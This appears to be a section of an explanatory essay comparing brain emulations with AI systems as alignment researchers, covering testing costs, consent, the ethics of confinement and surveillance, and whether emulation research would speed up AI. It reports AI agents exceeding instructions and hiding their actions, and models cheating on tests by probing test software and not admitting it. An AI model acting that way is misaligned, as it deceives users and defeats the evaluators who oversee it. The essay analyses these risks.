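Some critics argue that AI systems would be more trustworthy alignment researchers than emulations, because engineers can inspect and test them better. Developers have spent years building tools that show, imperfectly, what happens inside their models. An emulation's operators could record the activity of every simulated neuron, but they would have far fewer tools for interpreting it.

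Testing an emulation would also cost much more than testing an AI model. Putting a candidate through 10,000 ten-minute situations would take about 1,670 hours in total. At $40,000 an hour for an emulation's chips, the tests would cost about $67 million. An AI model that runs on 16 chips costs $32 an hour, so the same tests would cost about $53,000.

However, better testing has not yet made AI agents reliably honest. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, collected examples of misbehaviour for its 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* and has kept adding to them. Its list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its instructions and tried to hide what it was doing.

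CyberScoop describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking unrelated computer systems or probing the test software for the answers. The models did not admit they were cheating, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. More capable models were no more likely to cheat than others. The researchers suspect the cheating results from how developers train the models.

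If they are right, an emulated researcher would lack that cause of cheating, because nobody would have trained its brain by rewarding high scores on millions of graded tasks. Its operators could bring the problem back by keeping whichever copies scored best. People also cheat for other reasons, and a faithful copy would keep any tendency to cheat that the original had.

AI still has the advantage that developers can test it cheaply, running a model through the same tasks thousands of times and measuring how often it cheats. For an emulation, they would largely have to guess that rate from the original person's reputation. AI systems that do well in such tests therefore look safer and cheaper than emulations for work that others can check, such as proofs and repeatable experiments.

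The comparison between emulations and AI models is closer when the task is to judge whether an AI system is deceiving its makers. AI models trained in similar ways may share a flaw, so one might fail to notice it in another. A human mind is less likely to have that flaw, but a living researcher offers the same advantage at a small fraction of the price and without a brain scan. An emulation would add only the ability to run faster and be copied, both of which also make it riskier than the living person.

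### Who could consent?

The scan would destroy the original brain. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg compares this to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. A team could ask for volunteers who were already dying, but that would limit which researchers it could choose, and illness might have damaged the volunteers' brains.

A volunteer's agreement would matter somewhat to the copy, which would remember giving it. But the volunteer would have agreed without knowing what living as software is like, and the copy might change its mind. After spending $100 billion on a brain map, a government would be strongly tempted to ignore a copy that asked to stop.

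Pausing an emulation seems less serious than deleting it, because its operators can restart it. Deletion is harder to judge if a recent backup exists. Sandberg suggests that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which they lose only the memories formed since the last backup. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die.

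A project could choose volunteers who did not mind the idea of being deleted, but those volunteers would have unusual views about the value of a life. They could be bad people to put in charge of deciding how much risk others should face.

A copy would also depend completely on whoever owned its hardware. Chomanski argues that emulations would be less vulnerable if they could earn money and choose among competing organisations that protected them. That would be difficult during a strict pause, when an emulation might be able to run at only a few monitored sites. An independent organisation could keep a backup, with the right to run it if the hardware's owner behaved badly, though each backup would give thieves another target.

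### Does making a mind safe mean mistreating it?

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that many ordinary safety measures would be serious wrongs if someone used them on a person. Their example is Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds from the scans of thousands of volunteers and then spends years making safe. They list ten wrongs that the company might commit. Six correspond closely to methods that a cautious operator would want to use:

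| Safety measure | Purpose | Possible wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staging fake escapes and releases | See what the emulation does when it thinks it is free | Deception |
| Monitoring its thoughts | Catch dangerous plans early | Surveillance |
| Editing its beliefs and goals | Remove dangerous aims | Brainwashing |
| Keeping it in a sealed virtual world | Prevent escape | Confinement |
| Limiting its abilities | Stop it from gaining power | Stunting |
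| Deleting versions that fail tests | Keep only the safe ones | Destruction |

The other four are creating Emma to be used, making her suffer, exploiting her work and giving her no say in the rules she lives under. Bradley and Saad argue that a company would have to avoid or justify each of these wrongs, and that giving Emma pleasure afterwards would not cancel them, though they do not claim that ethical treatment is impossible. Emma's consent could not easily solve the problem either, because the company shapes her mind before she can consent and has to deceive her to test her.

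Some of this applies less to a copy of a particular researcher. Emma's makers have to shape her values because she starts as an incoherent average of many brains, but a good copy of a decent person should not need this. Before the scan, the person could also agree to surprise tests, much as pilots accept unannounced drills. The copy would still have to be confined and monitored, and the agreement could hardly cover years of deception.

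The scale would also be much smaller. In the story, Emma goes through about 10 million years of experience in just under two years, as much as more than five million emulations running at once at human speed. A project during a pause might run ten. It could still treat them wrongly, but the total harm would be far less.

Defenders of a project might reply that mistreating a few emulations is better than risking everyone's life. Bradley and Saad are wary of such arguments because people have often used them to justify harming outsiders for their own group's benefit. The argument is more persuasive if the emulations are volunteers who share the goal, and much less so if living researchers or AI systems could do the same work.

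Treating emulations well can also make them safer. An emulated researcher who discovered that its last three "releases" were staged might stop believing its operators, who need honest answers from it. If the operators deleted every copy that complained, they would keep both the contented copies and the ones that had learned to hide their anger.

### A faulty emulation that cannot speak

Nobody knows whether an emulation would feel anything. Chomanski describes an argument by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness might depend on the brain's particular biological hardware, in which case simulating its neurons might not be enough. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to assign at least a 50 percent chance that Emma is conscious and has interests that matter morally. They say that even a 1 percent chance that her interests matter as much as a person's would require her makers to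 justify how they treat her.

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for emulated animals. According to BioEdge, this means assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal and treating it accordingly. Sandberg told Live Science that people should give human emulations the same benefit of the doubt.

The first human emulations may need this protection most. A bad scan or a wrong setting could leave one in constant pain or terror and damage the circuits it would use to speak. Its builders might see only runaway activity and treat it as a software fault. According to io9, Sandberg has warned that an emulation might have a life not worth living and be unable to express its wishes.

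Suppose a project runs 100 failed versions of an emulation for a week each before it gets one right. If each has a 10 percent chance of being conscious and in severe pain, the expected harm is ten person-weeks of severe pain, and perhaps none of them could ask anyone to stop.

Builders could reduce this risk by running early versions for only a few seconds at a time and stopping whenever activity linked to pain rose sharply. They could also simulate painkillers or leave out the pain system, as Sandberg suggests for emulated animals. But a badly damaged brain might suffer in ways its builders did not recognise, and removing pain could change how an emulated person thinks.

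Developers would have to decide what to do with failed emulations. Sandberg says people might have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations, and that it is unclear whether storing one while trying to build a better version would be acceptable. Storage would at least stop any suffering and leave open the chance of repair. A responsible project would set aside money for repairs before switching on the first emulation.

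## Would the research bring dangerous AI closer?

Emulation research could bring dangerous AI closer by revealing how brains learn. A $100 million project would probably bring it forward by a few days at most, but a programme large enough to emulate a person within ten years might do so by months or years. AI developers could use a brain's learning rules long before anyone finished an emulation. A pause would delay this but not prevent it.

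### Why partial success could do harm

Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, accepts that a finished human emulation would be very good for the world, because it could make itself smarter and then help to prevent a disaster. The harm would come from what researchers produce along the way:

1. Brain research advances piece by piece. Some regions, cells and processes are far easier to measure than others, so researchers will be able to model many parts of the brain long before they can model all of it.
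2. A partial brain emulation, meaning a working model of some of the brain's parts or mechanisms, can be powerful even if it never speaks or behaves like a person. A very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, and so would the tools for making one.
3. AI developers can use these parts first. An emulator has to match a human brain, whereas a developer only has to make something work. The developer could enlarge a modelled piece of cortex, train it on ordinary AI tasks and let the training fill any gaps.
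4. The result would be a more capable AI without whatever makes people decent.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving almost all the problems of emulation would be great, but solving between 5 and 95 percent of them would be "quite bad". A project is much more likely to stall partway than to finish, so the research is harmful by default.

The second step looks hard to avoid. People want emulated researchers because they expect them to do things that AI cannot. If they are right, the project must put those abilities into a computer, and some of them would probably appear before the project is finished.

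The 5 to 95 percent range is less convincing, because the risk depends on which problems the project has solved. A team could solve imaging, storage and tracing, which account for most of the cost, and still know nothing new about learning. Another could spend a small part of the budget on update rules and find the one result AI developers wanted.

Benson-Tilsen allows several exceptions. An emulation of fast electrical signals alone might be easy to build and useful. Wiring maps might do more good than harm. Partial emulations might be harder to exploit than they seem. Or another group might already have found the brain's learning methods, in which case an emulation project would reveal little new.

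One commenter on the essay objects that copying a brain might not give engineers a theory of intelligence, since they can already see every number inside a language model and still don't have one. But developers might not need a theory, because they routinely enlarge and train networks they don't understand.

### What would a wiring map give away?

Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, argues that mapping the brain would help AI safety more than it would help AI developers. Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes mainly from general learning methods run by the cortex and a few other large regions. In this account, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits for innate drives such as hunger, fear of pain and the social instincts behind morality.

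A map would reveal much less about the first kind than the second. In the cortex, it would mostly record what an animal had learned rather than how it learned, much as a trained AI model's weights don't show how its developers trained it. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex intensively for decades, so Byrnes expects one more dataset to add little.

The innate drives depend on many separate circuits, each with its own design. In a reply to Benson-Tilsen's essay, Byrnes estimates that a few thousand neuron groups are involved and says that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show which groups to study first, though it would not explain what each one does.

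Future AI developers may have to give their systems something like innate drives, and knowing how human drives work would then help them. Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They point out that existing cubic-millimetre samples of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

The order of discovery matters for emulation too. If neuroscientists understood the cortex before the drives, Byrnes thinks they might build emulations as clever as the original people but without the drives that made those people safe. But if they already had a complete map of a human brain, emulation might arrive a year or two before other AI of the same ability, given enough effort and luck.

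Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. In his reply, Byrnes accepts that a project aiming at a true human emulation would probably do harm, and he defends only brain mapping and a few related activities. Benson-Tilsen says his essay is not mainly about mapping, but he worries that a published map would make partial emulations much easier to build.

Neither has direct evidence about mammals. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that soon after the male fly map came out, developers had versions of it playing *Doom* and trading Bitcoin. These were toys and don't show that the wiring improved AI, but they show that a map's makers cannot control what people try with it once it is public.

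### How the one-day estimate works

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the project's share of one year's relevant neuroscience spending:

3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The formula does not include the number of years until advanced AI, because two effects cancel. A longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute, but it also makes $100 million a smaller share of total neuroscience spending over that period.

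| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives earlier by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The 3 percent figure is based partly on the history of AI. The memo lists 20 important ideas in AI and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two, the original idea of a neural network and a type of network for recognising images. Five more have a weak connection to neuroscience, and the other 13, including the transformer design behind today's language models, have none. The author considers zero the most likely value for neuroscience's contribution, and the average is higher only because of a small chance that neuroscience matters a lot.

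The 7 percent figure is based on world spending of $1 billion to $2 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to computation. Elsewhere the same memo gives $2 billion to $4 billion, which would roughly halve the answer. The result is a day, so errors of this size hardly matter.

A much more important assumption is that a dollar of emulation research helps AI as much as an average dollar of neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen agrees that neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far, but attributes this to how little neuroscientists have understood about the brain. Researchers close to emulating a human brain would understand far more, so the historical average would be a poor guide to how much their work would help AI.

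The estimate also applies to a small project. Multiplying it by 1,000, to match a $100 billion human map, gives about 800 days. That is too crude to use as a forecast, because most of the money would go on microscopes and each extra dollar would probably teach less than the one before. But the memo also considers a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight worth five years of AI progress. If a crash programme raised that chance by 20 percentage points, it would bring advanced AI forward by a year on average:

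0.20 × 5 years = 1 year

So the one-day figure is good evidence that small grants for mapping or worm emulation do little harm, but it provides almost no evidence about the programme that a ten-year pause would require.

### Flourish

At least one well-funded company expects that AI researchers can still learn from neuroscience. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Thomas Reardon, who led work on Meta's Neural Band, was raising money for Flourish. In June, SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) relayed a report in *Wired* that the company had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Other investors included GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company.

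Both outlets say the aim is AI that uses less energy. Flourish says a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of Flourish's neuroscientists as wanting to collect brain data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm". These aims fit together, since a company that found out how brains learn with so little energy could try to build AI that does the same.

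Flourish has five times the money in the memo's estimate and intends to turn brain research into AI, so it would have good reason to use an emulation project's results. But Flourish's own research also weakens the case against such a project, because leaking an insight that Flourish was about to find anyway would add less harm.

### What happens to leaks during a pause?

Another commenter argues that leaks don't matter either way, because if governments ban AI research, nobody can use what leaks, and if they don't, AI companies will succeed without it. That argument would be good if a ban were permanent and perfectly enforced. During a ten-year pause, though, the insights would accumulate in papers and in people's heads, and everyone could use them as soon as the pause ended.

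Suppose developers would need four years after a pause to build dangerous AI, but ten years of brain research during the pause cut this to two. The research would have used up two of the ten years the pause had gained. To make up for that, its results would have to be worth more than two years of ordinary alignment work.

Some people would not wait for the end. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot count ideas, and an efficient learning method would reduce the number of chips a secret project needed. If each chip managed 400 trillion useful operations per second, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored would take about five years to reach their limit of 10²⁴ operations:

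10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 156 million seconds

If a method copied from the brain achieved the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, the project would need only six months, and the people running it would no longer have to hide a data centre. A pause that relies on counting chips is therefore especially vulnerable to the kind of discovery that Flourish hopes to make. Governments could ban that company's work, but an emulation programme with an official exemption might make the same discovery.

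An exemption would also attract AI researchers. Byrnes warns that people developing alternatives to language models often say their work helps safety, and usually believe it. During a pause, research that governments had meant to stop could continue under the respectable name of "emulation".

The emergency programme had about a 14 percent chance of producing an emulation before a pause collapsed, and so about an 86 percent chance of producing only partial results. If those results did harm, success would have to do about six times as much good as they did harm for the programme to be worthwhile. The ratio would be much lower if the programme tended to fail at tracing or chemistry, before producing anything useful to AI developers.

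Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen partly disagree about whether to risk speeding up AI. Byrnes would accept a small risk in return for knowledge that might help solve alignment, while Benson-Tilsen doubts that people can solve it soon and would rather protect the delay. A ten-year pause seems to favour Byrnes's view, since governments would have set aside a limited period in which to solve the problem. But Byrnes also suggests that even a basic map of a human brain might not exist until 2040 or later, so a pause that began in 2027 might end before the map was useful.

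### Could a project keep its results secret?

A secret project could in theory build a human emulation without helping AI developers, but Benson-Tilsen thinks a leakproof project on this scale is implausible. Staff leave and take their knowledge with them, and others can learn what to try just from hearing that a method works.

The size of the workforce makes a big difference. Suppose each person who knows something important has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in any year. With 2,000 such people over nine years, the project should expect 18 leaks. If only 50 people knew the learning rules, the chance of at least one leak would be much lower:

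1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 36 percent

Keeping the group that small would slow the work. When an early emulation fails, the fault could lie in the chemistry, the tracing or the learning rules, so the people looking for it need to know about all three. Secrecy would also stop outside laboratories from checking the results, which is a serious loss because the builders might not notice that an emulation's values have changed.

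Secrecy would also make a pause harder to verify. Rival governments would have to trust that a closed laboratory full of AI chips and brain data was not developing AI. They could send inspectors, but the inspectors would learn some of the secrets. A joint international project would reduce suspicion, but more people in more countries would then be able to leak the secrets.

### Mapping without studying learning

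A project could instead map the wiring without studying the update rules. It could still build a frozen emulation, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that a one-minute human would be more useful than a language model, which AI companies already have.

In the discussion below the essay, Benson-Tilsen guesses how long an emulation would have to work coherently before many copies, passing tasks to one another, could save the world within five years:

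| Coherent working time | Benson-Tilsen's guess |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Very unlikely to be enough |
| 30 minutes | Still unlikely |
| 5–10 hours | Just about plausible, but perhaps extremely inefficient |
| 1 month | Probably enough |

These are off-the-cuff guesses. An emulation that could work for a month would need learning rules, which are the part most useful to AI developers. A project might put off studying them until everything else worked, but on the emergency schedule the mouse emulation needs them by 2031.

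Mapping alone might still be worth doing for a different purpose. The human hypothalamus is about 4,000 mm³, so imaging it with electron microscopes would take 640 scope-years at 6.25 mm³ per scope-year. About 160 machines could finish in four years, compared with the 48,000 needed to image the whole brain in that time. The team would also need chemical labels, because many circuits in the hypothalamus communicate through neuropeptides, but it would not have to map the cortex or publish anything about how the cortex learns.

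A map of the hypothalamus would give living researchers and their AI tools information about human drives without producing an emulated researcher. Benson-Tilsen doubts even that benefit, arguing that research which avoids the core of intelligence probably can't explain what a very intelligent mind will end up wanting. That may be right, but the map would cost far less than one of a whole brain and give AI developers much less to exploit.
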